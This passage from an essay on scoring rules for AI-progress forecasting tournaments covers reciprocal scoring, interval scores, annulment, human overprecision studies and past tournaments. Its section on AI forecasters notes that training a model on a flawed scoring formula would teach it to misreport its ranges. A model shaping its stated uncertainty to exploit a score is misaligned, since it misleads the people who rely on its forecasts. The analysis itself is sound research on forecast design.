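where f is their forecast, θ the truth, m the average of everyone's forecasts, a how much they care about being right and b the size of the prize. The best forecast is a weighted average of their estimate of θ and their guess at m, with weights a and b. Karger and colleagues assume that forecasters share no information at the start, so each person's estimate of the truth is also their best guess at the average, and they report it.

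Forecasters of AI share a lot of information, and this changes the result. Suppose everyone knows that the public trend points to a time horizon of 16 hours, and one entrant's own, equally reliable research points to 64. The entrant's best estimate is 32 hours, which is halfway between the two in doublings. But the other entrants haven't seen this research, and they will also lean towards the public figure. If every entrant gives equal weight to the truth and the prize, this entrant's best report in the model is about 25 hours. If they care only about the prize, they all report 16.

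Karger and colleagues recognise that private information is a problem and recommend large teams that share what they find. If someone finds an article, and each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it too, the chance that all 50 miss it is only 0.5%. Karger and colleagues also worry about laziness and about friends on opposite teams colluding, and suggest keeping the teams anonymous and having outsiders judge people's written reasoning.

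#### Two tests

In the first study, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures, for 30 June 2021, a little under four weeks ahead. They gave five quantiles for each, from 5% to 95%. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. One group's prizes were for accuracy, another's were for matching a panel of 17 superforecasters who answered the same questions, and the control group's were drawn by lot. The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations of the control group's errors, so lower is better.

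| Group | People | Error of the 50% quantile | Error of all five quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The two scored groups did not differ significantly on the 50% quantile (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. Their median survey times were also similar, at 41 and 44 minutes, compared with 37 for the control group.

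Across all five quantiles, the group scored on outcomes did slightly better (p = 0.03), but that measure is a poor test of whether ranges are honest. It adds up the squared distances between the outcome and each quantile, so a forecaster minimises its expected value by giving the mean of their belief for all five quantiles. It therefore favours narrow ranges, and the group scored on outcomes gave narrower ones. Judging by the median forecasts for each question, the reciprocal group's ranges were typically about 20% wider. They were wider on eight of the ten questions and equal on two.

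The study is also an easy test of the method, because the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. It shows that trying to match an accurate panel works about as well as trying to predict the outcomes directly. It doesn't test what happens when each group has only the other's forecasts to match.

The second study did use two such groups. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19, first as things stood and then under 13 policies or bundles of policies. They had two weeks, and the prize depended on the squared distance from the other team's median. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies by lives saved in 2020 in much the same order (rank correlation 0.83). Agreement was weaker away from the middle of the distribution, with correlations of 0.60 at the 25% quantile and 0.74 at the 75% quantile.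 Together, the teams expected the best bundle, masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, to save more than 40,000 lives.

Nobody can check those policy estimates directly, but the forecasts of deaths without new policies did resolve. Deaths in 2020 were just under 379,000, between the combined group's 75% and 95% quantiles. For 2021, the group's 95% quantile was 300,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. A reciprocal score would still have rewarded anyone who matched the group's 2021 range.

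Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by an average of 15%. The most common reason for the difference, given by seven people, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong.

#### What happens to the range

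The effect on the width of forecast ranges depends on what the organiser asks people to predict. Both studies compared each quantile with the panel's forecast of the same quantile, so entrants had to predict how wide the panel's range would be. If the entrant in the running example expects the panel to state 6 to 43 hours, their best report is that range, even though their own is 4 to 64 hours. This form of reciprocal scoring reproduces the panel's overconfidence and leads people who are less sure than the panel to report narrower ranges than they believe.

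An organiser could instead ask for a 90% interval for the panel's median and apply the interval score. The entrant then does best by reporting their honest belief about the panel's median, which can be far narrower than their belief about the world because the panel doesn't know what will happen either. Suppose the entrant expects the median to be near 16 hours, with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings. Their best range is about 11 to 23 hours. A reader who took that range for a forecast of the horizon itself would be badly misled, since the entrant sees only a 32% chance that the horizon will fall within it.

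In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call such measures a "silver standard", to be trusted only where they reduce noise or bias or help predict objective indicators. They suggest asking each long-run question twice, once about the world and once about the other team's median, so that forecasters get feedback within days. This separates a forecaster's range for the outcome from their range for the median, but only the second is rewarded quickly. They also suggest adding short-run questions about early signs of the long-run outcome. A proper score rewards honest ranges on the short-run questions, but not on the long-run outcome.

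### Asking what a panel will conclude later

Some questions are too vague to settle by measurement. For these, an organiser can ask forecasters to predict what a panel of experts will say when the time comes. Each forecaster's range then has to cover uncertainty about both the world and the panel's judgement, so it won't shrink the way it does when people predict a panel's current forecast. Forecasters still have to wait for the question to resolve, because a panel can't judge the state of AI in 2030 before then.

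The wording of one such question caused a dispute in 2025. In LEAP, its regular survey of AI experts, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match for events at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

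*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that a share of votes is not a probability. A person will answer 30% whether they are 51% or 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario. The post compares this with asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a volcano has erupted. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who sees a 49% chance of an eruption would answer 0%.

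One of the survey report's authors replied that predicting a panel's verdict makes it possible to reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer, but acknowledged that some people find the format unintuitive. By early December the institute had changed the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

The critic was right about the wording, but the scoring rule also affects whether a forecast of the vote share can be read as a probability. Under squared error, the best answer is the mean of the forecaster's distribution, so the person in the volcano example should answer 49%, which is their probability. Under absolute error, the best answer is the median, which is 0%. Even squared error recovers the probability only if the panel will be unanimous and right. For example, an expert might see a 25% chance of rapid progress, and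 expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Their best answer is then 35% under squared error and 20% under absolute error.

In its 2026 question on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by asking for the probability that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Because this is a yes/no event, a proper score rewards forecasters for reporting their honest probability, although that probability still reflects uncertainty about both AI and the panel.

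### Which version of a forecast counts

On questions that stay open for months, entrants can usually revise their forecasts, so the organiser has to decide which version to score. One option is to score the forecast standing on each day and average the penalties over the question's planned duration. Each day's forecast affects only that day's penalty, so entrants do best to keep their forecast equal to their current belief.

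Suppose the entrant in the running example learns steadily over the year, so that the variance of their belief stays proportional to the time left. If their median stays at 16 hours, their honest range is 4 to 64 hours in January, about 6 to 43 in July and 11 to 24 at the start of December. The expected interval score falls from 5.0 to 3.5 and then to 1.4. An entrant who updates every day expects an average penalty of 3.3, one who updates only in July expects 4.3, and one who never updates expects 5.0. An entrant who knows they won't return has no reason to widen their January range, because the organiser will compare it with the same outcome for every day's score.

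Averaging the penalty only over the days an entrant had a forecast would reward delay. Someone who joined for the last three months would expect a penalty of 1.7, half that of an equally skilled person who forecast all year. Filling the missing days with a wide default range removes most of this advantage.

The other option is to score only the last forecast. If entries close at the start of December, the entrant expects a penalty of 1.4 whatever they said in January. They have no reason to give an honest range early, or any range at all, and they have a reason to wait if rivals can see it. This is acceptable when the organiser only wants the final estimate, as Karger and colleagues did in their second study, where people made about four forecasts per question. An organiser who wants honest early forecasts can announce an early date and score each entrant's current forecast on that day.

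Scoring only the last forecast rewards entrants for forecasting 100%, whatever they believe, on a question that closes as soon as something happens. An example is whether any system's time horizon will pass 64 hours this year. If it happens in March, the organiser scores the forecast standing in March. If it never happens, the entrant can drop to 0% on the last day, so the March forecast counts only if the answer is yes. This is an extreme form of the early-resolution flaw that Sempere and Lawsen found in averaged Brier scores.

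### Annulled questions

Organisers sometimes have to annul a question because its source has disappeared or its terms no longer make sense. An annulled question adds nothing to anyone's total, or the same amount to everyone's, so entrants can ignore the cases in which it happens. Let s(x) be the chance that the question survives if the outcome is x, and g the density the entrant believes. The part of the expected penalty that depends on the report F is

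∫ s(x) S(F, x) g(x) dx.

An entrant's best report is their belief conditional on the question surviving. As with any penalty weighted by the outcome, they get it by multiplying their probability for each outcome by its weight, here the chance that the question survives given that outcome, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If annulment is equally likely whatever the outcome, the weights cancel and honest reporting is still best. Otherwise, the best report shifts away from outcomes that make annulment more likely.

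Time horizons could easily cause this problem, because very long ones may be impossible to measure. The table shows the best 90% interval for a question that the organiser might annul if the horizon passes 32 hours.

| Above 32 hours, the organiser | Best range, running example | Best range, twice as unsure |
|---|---|---|
| scores the question | 4 to 64 hours | 1 to 256 hours |
| annuls it half the time | 3.8 to 50 hours | 0.9 to 165 hours |
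| always annuls it | 3.6 to 29 hours | 0.7 to 28 hours |

If the organiser always annuls, the two upper ends almost coincide, although the two entrants disagree widely about how likely very long horizons are.

One question in the 2025 AI Digest survey was whether OpenAI's rating for persuasion, one of several risk categories in its safety framework, would rise from medium to high. Epoch AI reports that the median forecaster gave this a 40% chance, but OpenAI removed the category in April and the question never resolved. A forecaster might have suspected that OpenAI was more likely to drop a category whose rating was about to rise, though nothing in Epoch AI's account suggests that it had this motive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecaster put the chance of removal at 50% if the rating would otherwise have risen and 10% if not. If they believed there was a 40% chance of a rise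 before allowing for removal, their best forecast would be the chance of a rise given that the category stayed, which is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.54), or 27%.

Paying prizes before every question has resolved can have the same effect. Suppose a tournament asks when some machine will first exist, pays out at the end of 2030 and drops any question that hasn't resolved. An entrant who thinks there is a 10% chance that the machine will exist by then gets a score only if it does, so their best range lies entirely before 2031. Asking for the probability that the machine will exist by the end of 2030 avoids this, because the organiser can score a "no" on time.

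### When the yardstick moves

A question can also stay open while the thing it measures changes. The AI Digest survey asked for the best score in 2025 on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July and kept revising instructions afterwards, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. The survey's organisers first resolved the question at 66.3% and later changed this to 72.6%. For an entrant with an 80% interval of 45% to 68%, the change would have raised the interval score from 23 to 69, because the new figure was outside the interval.

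Other questions in the survey shifted in similar but less obvious ways. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, forecasters saw a starting score of about 25% from OpenAI's own tests, but the final score came from Epoch AI, whose best result for the same model was about 19%. The final score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, covered only five of its seven tasks.

Entrants have to allow for such changes, which widens their honest range. Suppose an entrant's belief about a score on the original tasks has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and they think revisions could shift the score by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 6 points. The combined standard deviation is √(10² + 6²), or about 11.7 points, so the honest range is 17% wider. Readers may attribute the extra width to uncertainty about AI, although it partly reflects uncertainty about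 how the benchmark will be maintained.

Organisers can reduce this by naming the benchmark version and the evaluator in advance, along with a substitute in case either disappears. They can also set an upper limit in advance and score any result too high to measure at that limit, instead of annulling the question. Entrants then still have to account for the chance that the result passes the limit.

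## How people set their ranges when a score is at stake

The calculations so far assume that entrants know how unsure they are and that they report the range with the lowest expected penalty. Psychologists and economists have tested both assumptions, mostly on students. People give ranges that are far too narrow even when the ranges aren't scored, so a badly designed scoring rule can't be the only cause of narrow forecasts.

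### How often ranges contain the truth

In a study first reported in 1969, Alpert and Raiffa asked students for 98% intervals, and 42% of the intervals missed the true value instead of the expected 2%. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for 95% intervals on 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. The intervals contained the true value 43% of the time, and none of the 43 people was calibrated. In *Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy call such excessive certainty overprecision and report that 90% intervals contain the right answer less than half the time.

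If the entrant in the running example gave a "90%" range with only a 50% chance of containing the outcome, the range would run from about 9 to 28 hours instead of 4 to 64. Measured in doublings, that is 41% as wide as the honest range. In Soll and Klayman's (2004) experiments, ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as calibration required. Under the interval score, the entrant's narrower range would raise the expected penalty from 5.0 to 8.9.

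Ranges can also miss too often because their widths vary at random. An entrant who sets ranges at half the honest width on half the questions, and at one and a half times the honest width on the rest, has the right average width but only 79% coverage. Soll and Klayman found that this variation contributes to overconfidence, but that the main cause is ranges that are systematically too narrow.

Yaniv and Foster calculated the factor by which each person would have had to widen their ranges to reach 95% coverage. The median was 17. If errors followed a bell curve, a factor of about 3.5 would have been enough. The actual factor is much larger because people are occasionally wildly wrong, and with 42 questions, the third-worst miss determines how wide the ranges have to be.

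*An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) suggests widening intuitive ranges by a fixed rule. Its author guessed that the American football player Tom Brady had passed for 20,000 to 100,000 yards in his career. Stretching that range by a factor of 1.5 on a log scale gave a 50% range of 13,000 to 150,000. The true figure, 89,214, was already inside the first guess. Choosing the factor is hard because no single one suits everyone. In Yaniv and Foster's study, the middle half of participants needed factors between 11 and 25 to reach 95% coverage.

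Expertise doesn't seem to improve coverage. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked IT professionals and University of California, San Diego students for ranges on questions about both the IT industry and the university. Experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they contained it no more often than non-experts' ranges. An AI researcher may therefore give a more accurate median than other entrants, but ranges that miss just as often.

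### The way of asking changes the range

An organiser can ask for an 80% interval directly, or ask for two separate bounds, one that the truth has a 90% chance of exceeding and one that it has a 90% chance of falling below. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Soll and Klayman found less overconfidence with two separate bounds, and suggested that producing each one makes people draw on more evidence. Mandelkern and a co-author report in a forum post that 39% of the ranges Soll and Klayman asked for directly contained the truth, compared with 57% of those built from two bounds. If errors were bell-shaped and both kinds of range were equally well centred, the direct ranges would be 40% as wide as they needed to be to contain the truth 80% of the time, and the two-bound ranges 62% as wide.

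People are much better at judging a range than at producing one. In the two experiments of *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), overconfidence almost vanished when participants, instead of producing intervals, estimated the probability that the same intervals contained the quantity. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes a 2005 study by Teigen and Jørgensen, who asked participants for 90% intervals for quantities such as the population of Spain. When later asked how likely their intervals were to be right, the same participants gave much lower figures, such as 50%.

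In a dissertation, Haran divided all the possible values into bins and asked people for the probability of each. Ranges computed from these answers contained the truth significantly more often than 90% intervals or separate 5% and 95% quantiles from the same people. But Eyting and Schmidt (2021) found that preset bins anchor people's answers. If an organiser's bins for the time horizon stop at 64 hours, entrants may conclude that longer horizons are far-fetched. Eyting and Schmidt instead asked for several point predictions, each rewarded so that a different quantile was the best answer. Participants found this method easier and finished faster, and it was more accurate when their beliefs differed.

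Another method lets people choose a range and then say how confident they are in it. *How To Survey Confidence* cites a study in which experts did this, and their 80% intervals contained the correct answer 68.1% of the time. The table lists results for different people and questions, so only the two Soll and Klayman rows are directly comparable.

| Study | What people gave | Stated confidence | Contained the truth |
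|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa | One range | 98% | 58% |
| Yaniv and Foster | One range | 95% | 43% |
| McKenzie and colleagues | One range | 90% | About 50% |
| Soll and Klayman | One range | 80% | 39% |
| Soll and Klayman | Two separate bounds | 80% | 57% |
| Experts in *How To Survey Confidence* | A range, then their confidence in it | 80% | 68% |

### Narrow ranges that tell the listener something

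Yaniv and Foster think people give narrow ranges because listeners want them. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), they propose that people trade accuracy against informativeness. In one study, they told respondents that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and asked which of two estimates was better, 140 to 150 or 50 to 300. About 90% chose the first, although only the second contains 159.

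This preference is defensible, and at the 90% level the interval score also favours the narrow range. That range is 10 wide and misses by 9, so its penalty is 10 + 20 × 9 = 190, compared with 250 for the wide range. At the 95% level the narrow range's penalty rises to 370, and the wide range scores better. The interval score also trades width against misses, but its rate depends on the stated probability, while people seem to use their own rate whatever probability the organiser states.

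Yaniv and Foster's 1997 experiments support this. Besides the group that gave 95% intervals, 44 University of Chicago students answered the same questions as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. These students chose among scales of different coarseness, such as centuries, decades or single years. Their ranges were not significantly narrower than the 95% intervals.

People in the 95% group still tended to give wider ranges on the questions where they were further off. The correlation between the width of a person's ranges and the size of their errors averaged 0.76. An organiser can therefore use an entrant's widths to tell which questions that entrant finds hard, even if all the ranges are too narrow.

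Yaniv and Foster add that forecasters are rewarded immediately for being informative, but are rewarded for being right only once the answer is known. In a tournament on AI progress, that may take a year.

The conflict between giving an informative range and giving one that is likely to be right is worst for people who know little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let respondents choose how precise to make their answers. Respondents who knew enough could find a range that met both goals. The others often gave an informative answer they had too little confidence in, unless they could say "don't know". In a tournament, skipping a question is the equivalent of "don't know". The organiser may lose the widest honest ranges if entrants can skip, but some of those ranges may be too narrow if entrants have to answer.

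### Does paying for accuracy help?

A proper rule changes the trade-off by tying pay to misses. In *Overconfident for real?*, Krawczyk (2011) tested a reward built from tilted losses that are lowest at the true quantiles, the same principle as the interval score. Participants paid this way gave wider ranges than the control group, and more of their ranges contained the true value. This payment had a stronger effect than feedback or an explicit warning. Krawczyk concludes that narrow ranges partly reflect a lack of mental effort, which payment can correct.

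In *Eliciting interval beliefs*, Peeters and Wolk (2017) used the interval score in an experiment where participants forecast when a time series would end, gradually learning how it behaved. Participants gave better ranges when the series' volatility was low than when it was high. This is discouraging for questions on AI, where honest ranges are wide and there is little past data.

Paying for accurate probabilities had no significant effect on forecasting errors in a field experiment by Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), *Calibration and incentives*. They collected 2,318 forecasts from 190 amateur bridge players at four tournaments in Warsaw. After the bidding in each deal, players wrote down the chance that the declarer would make the contract. At two tournaments, three randomly chosen players got 100 złoty each, about 23 euros. At the other two, three players got between 0 and 200 złoty depending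 on their average Brier score. Calibration was poor. Declarers made about 40% of the contracts that forecasters had called nearly impossible, and only about 75% of those called nearly certain.

This is weak evidence against proper scores because the players knew that accuracy would be rewarded but didn't know the details of the formula. Also, the main measure of accuracy was the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome. This linear penalty favours exaggeration, so it could have hidden an improvement in honesty.

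Krawczyk and Wilamowski also review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Schraw and colleagues found in 1993 that incentives improved calibration. In 1997, Yates, Lee and Bush compared people's stated confidence with how they valued bets on their own answers. The American participants were more overconfident when betting, while the Chinese participants showed no difference between the two measures.

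Feedback and training have had modest success in improving people's ranges. Alpert and Raiffa's students still gave narrow ranges after warnings, and Yaniv and Foster write that later attempts to improve calibration had relatively little success.

### Risk aversion and lottery tickets

A proper rule guarantees honesty only for people who want the best average score. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) point out in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* that this excludes anyone whose attitude to risk affects their choices. A risk-averse person would accept a somewhat lower average payment to avoid a very low one.

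Risk aversion pulls forecasts on yes/no questions towards 50%. Suppose an organiser pays $100 times one minus the Brier score, and a forecaster values money in proportion to its square root. If the forecaster believes the probability of yes is 70%, they do best by reporting about 65%. This lowers their payment a little if the answer is yes, but raises it by more if the answer is no.

With the interval score, risk aversion makes ranges wider, because extra width raises the penalty for a hit slightly and lowers the much larger penalty for a miss. To see by how much, let the entrant minimise the average of exp(aS), where S is the penalty and a measures how strongly they dislike large ones. Setting the derivative with respect to the upper end u to zero gives

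E[exp(aS) × 1{X > u}] / E[exp(aS)] = α/2.

When each outcome is weighted by how much its penalty hurts the forecaster, the probability above u must still be 5%. Misses hurt most, so the unweighted probability above u must be less than 5%.

With a = 0.05, an entrant would accept a guaranteed penalty of 12.4 to avoid a 50/50 chance of 0 or 20. In the running example, this entrant does best by stating a range of about 3.2 to 79 hours instead of 4 to 64. The entrant who is twice as unsure does best by stating about 0.4 to 650 hours instead of 1 to 256.

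This makes Krawczyk's result harder to interpret. Paid participants may have given wider ranges because they thought harder or because they wanted to avoid a large loss, and either would raise the hit rate.

Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, remove the effect of risk attitudes by paying in chances to win. The organiser works out the penalty, draws a random number, and gives the forecaster a fixed prize if the penalty is below that number and a smaller prize otherwise. If p is the overall chance of the larger prize and U is the value of money to the forecaster, their expected value is

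U(small) + p × [U(large) − U(small)].

The term in brackets is a fixed positive number, so the forecaster wants the highest p whatever the shape of U. When the number is drawn uniformly between 0 and the maximum penalty, an honest report gives the lowest expected penalty and therefore the highest p. In Hossain and Okui's experiments, this rule brought reports closer to the true probability than the ordinary squared score did.

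Offerman and colleagues keep the scoring rule unchanged and correct the reported probabilities. They first ask people about events with known probabilities to measure how each person's reports are distorted, then reverse that distortion in the person's reports about other events.

As with the ELF lottery, the benefit of honesty is hard to notice. If outcomes are again limited to 1 to 256 hours, the entrant in the running example has a 96.9% chance of winning the prize with the honest range and a 95.2% chance with a range half as wide. For a $100 prize, that difference is worth less than $2.

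### When explaining the rule makes reports less truthful

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested whether people who understand the lottery rule are more honest. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to state that chance, so an honest student only had to repeat the number. A student who stated a chance of q had a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue.

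All the students read that accurate reporting gave the best chance of winning. Those who also saw the exact chances for each possible answer misreported the known number 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who saw no figures. Each group had about 60 students.

| Information given | False reports, all questions | False reports when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% |
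| Short description of the payment procedure | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Exact chances plus a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Exact chances | 41.5% | 52.8% |

In the group with exact chances, false reports leaned towards 50%, perhaps because misreporting only slightly lowers the chance of winning. For an urn with an 80% chance of being red, saying 80% gives a 96% chance of winning on red and 36% on blue, or 84% overall. Saying 70% gives 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. A student who compares the two reports sees that saying 70% gains 15 points on blue and loses 5 on red, and has to weight the gain by 20% and the loss by 80% to see why honesty is better. The lean towards 50% disappeared when students had the calculator, which did this weighting for them.

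Students also learned from experience to misreport. In another group, students saw their chances of winning only after each round, and false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

Risk aversion doesn't explain these results, because the lottery was supposed to remove its effect and students' measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. People also misreported under the ordinary squared score. When the known chance was not 50%, they did so 39.2% of the time if they saw the incentives and 25.6% of the time if they did not.

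Repeating a known number may seem an odd task, so Danz and colleagues also asked 142 students at another university how likely they were to come first, second, third or fourth in an arithmetic contest. When students had no figures on the incentives, men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women did, after adjusting for performance. With the figures, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant, because men's reports moved towards the middle.

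*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon. In that comparison, methods with theoretically correct incentives didn't always produce better data than asking people without paying them for accuracy.

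Danz and colleagues suggest simpler rewards, such as paying entrants if the outcome falls within fixed bounds around their best guess. People understand this easily, but their answers, like modal intervals, don't show how unsure they are. Hiding the formula isn't realistic in a prize tournament either. A better choice would be a calculator that lets entrants enter a belief and shows the average penalty for each range if that belief is right. In the experiment, though, students who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking benefited most from the calculator.

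These experiments concern probabilities, so they don't show what happens to ranges. If the cause is that people want to do tolerably well whatever happens, explaining the interval score should lead them to set wider ranges, since a wider range protects against a bad score. That might counteract overprecision, but only by adding a second error.

### AI forecasters

Language models now compete in these tournaments too. In its spring 2026 contest, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, 31% of which required a numeric answer. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. As a team, they beat the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. The bots have improved, but a score averaged over all question types doesn't show whether their ranges have the right width.

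Bots can exploit a scoring formula more thoroughly than people can. On some questions with whole-number answers, bot makers raised their log scores by putting thin spikes of probability on the possible values. People drawing a curve by hand would have to click very carefully to do the same, so Metaculus converts such questions to a discrete format when it finds them.

*Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes cases where an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 doubted its own correct analysis. One question asked whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent multiplied turnout in the primary by the historical ratio of general-election to primary turnout and got 1.34 million, but it called the ratio unstable and gave a probability of 25%. More than 2 million people voted. In another case, the agent identified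 how the UN Security Council would later adopt a ceasefire resolution and cited the right precedent, but gave this an 8% chance.

These examples came from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, so they can't show how common the fault is. Even a calibrated forecaster will see some of the events it rated at 8% happen. "Underconfident" is an ambiguous label here, because 8% is a confident forecast that something won't happen. In a third case, the agent gave an 85% chance to a large fall in the Argentine peso that did not occur, which looks more like ordinary overconfidence. The survey of Metaculus bots is weak evidence against general underconfidence, since bots whose makers pushed forecasts towards 0% or 100% tended to score lower.

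In theory, training a model on a proper score should correct the width of its ranges more reliably than paying a person does, because the model doesn't have to understand the formula. If developers reward it over thousands of resolved questions, training favours the kinds of reports that scored well, and under a proper rule honest reports score best on average. Training on a flawed formula would teach the model to misreport just as efficiently. With the interval score capped at 10 for a miss, a model with the beliefs in the running example would learn to state 5.2 to 50 hours. The choice between proper rules could also matter if the model's stated widths vary at random around the intended ones, because the log score would then favour aiming wide and CRPS would favour aiming narrow.

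### How much of the narrowness a better formula could remove

In the running example, a cap of 10 on misses reduces the best range from 4 doublings to 3.3, while typical overprecision reduces the stated range to 1.6. In a tournament with a proper rule or a loose cap, most of the narrowness therefore probably comes from the entrants, and correcting the formula would remove little of it. But with a tight cap of 4, a perfectly calibrated entrant does best by stating 9.2 to 28 hours, and typical overprecision would produce almost the same range, 9 to 28. A reader who sees only the range can't tell which caused it.

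A proper rule also gives an overprecise entrant good reason to start widening a range, but little reason to widen it fully. Widening from 9–28 hours to 5.7–45 lowers the expected penalty from 8.9 to 5.5 and raises coverage from 50% to 78%. Widening further to the honest range of 4–64 lowers the penalty by only another half a point. Even entrants who respond to every noticeable gain might therefore stop short of 90% coverage. Krawczyk's experiment is the only one here in which payment by a proper rule clearly widened people's ranges.

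Changing how the question is asked looks at least as promising as changing the scoring formula. In Soll and Klayman's comparison, asking for two bounds instead of one range raised coverage by 18 percentage points. An organiser can do this without altering the interval score, which already scores each end separately. To measure how much a particular formula affects the ranges people set, an organiser could randomly assign entrants to a capped or an uncapped score on the same questions and compare the widths of their ranges before any question resolves.

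## What AI tournaments have used, and how wide the forecasts were

Organisers have asked for AI forecasts in forms ranging from a full distribution to a best guess with an optional range. The rewards they offered have ranged from $7,500 for first place to a yearly email. Only some of these designs let us check whether people's ranges were too narrow.

| Tournament or survey | Start | Form of answer | Reward |
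|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting AI Progress, on Metaculus | 2020 | Mostly full distributions | Cash for the top five |
| Steinhardt's questions, on Hypermind | 2021 | Full distributions of limited width | Shares of $30,000 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | Quantiles and probabilities | Rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments |
| Carlini's survey | 2024 | 90% intervals and probabilities | A yearly email |
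| AI Digest survey | 2024 | Best guesses, optional 80% intervals, probabilities | A place on a leaderboard |
| LEAP | 2025 | 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, probabilities | Prizes for accuracy |

### Rank prizes on Metaculus

Forecasting AI Progress ran on Metaculus from December 2020 to May 2023, with $50,000 in prizes. Its 90 questions, in three rounds of about 30 each, covered benchmarks and other indicators 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. The score combined a forecaster's own accuracy with their accuracy relative to the community, averaged over the time a question was open. Metaculus told entrants to expect the highest score if they reported their true beliefs.

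However, the prizes depended on rank. The top five in each round and the top five overall shared $43,500, and the other $6,500 was for essays on the long-term future of AI. First place overall paid $7,500, third $3,500, fifth $1,500 and sixth nothing. An entrant sure of third place would therefore have gained $250 on average by swapping it for an even chance of first or sixth. Sempere and Lawsen cite Metaculus tournaments as an example where prizes encourage forecasters to distort their probabilities.

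To qualify for a prize, entrants had to answer every question in a round, which stopped them from skipping the hard ones. But some questions would resolve only after Metaculus had paid the prizes. Metaculus told entrants that these questions might be the most important but would not affect their score or rank. Entrants therefore had the least incentive to be honest in the forecasts that looked furthest ahead, where honest ranges should be widest.

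Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023, out of 111 by his count. He took Metaculus's combined forecast when each question closed and checked where in that distribution the outcome fell. Over all the questions, he found no significant departure from the even spread that a calibrated forecast should produce. The results differed by category, with benchmark scores rising faster than forecast and computing power and the number of research papers growing more slowly than forecast.

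Another of Prieto's findings suggests that the lower ends of the distributions were too high. When a forecast was too optimistic about progress, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10% quantile than between the 10% quantile and the median. For a calibrated forecast, only one in five of those outcomes should fall below the 10% quantile. If about half of the 69 outcomes were below the median, then at least 17, or about a quarter of the total, were below the 10% quantile. That is about 15 percentage points more than the expected 10%. With 69 outcomes, the test he used detects only gaps larger than about 16 points, so it could easily have missed this one.

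Prieto also reports an average log score of 0.70 for the AI forecasts, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this type on Metaculus. Higher scores are better, and a flat distribution over the question's range scores zero. If the scores use natural logarithms, as in Metaculus's FAQ, the AI forecasts typically put about twice as much density on the outcome as a flat distribution would, and forecasts across the site put almost nine times as much. About 30% of the AI forecasts did worse than the flat distribution.

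Prieto suggests that the AI questions may have been harder, or that forecasters may have put less effort into them despite the prize money. Metaculus's question ranges could also explain the gap. As with the Baseline score, a wide range raises the result, and ranges about four times narrower than usual would account for the whole gap. Metaculus had earlier given a set of 11 numerical AI questions to some of its best forecasters and to AI safety experts, and that set averaged 1.77.

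Neither the number of forecasters nor the time between a question's closing and its resolution had a detectable effect on the score. All these results are for the combined forecast, so they don't show whether individual entrants narrowed their ranges to chase a top-five place. Averaging many people's distributions usually produces a distribution wider than most of the individual ones, which could hide such narrowing.

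### A tool that limited the width

Hypermind, a commercial forecasting platform, ran the same questions in parallel. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended a $121,124 contract for Hypermind's part, more than twice the prize pool.

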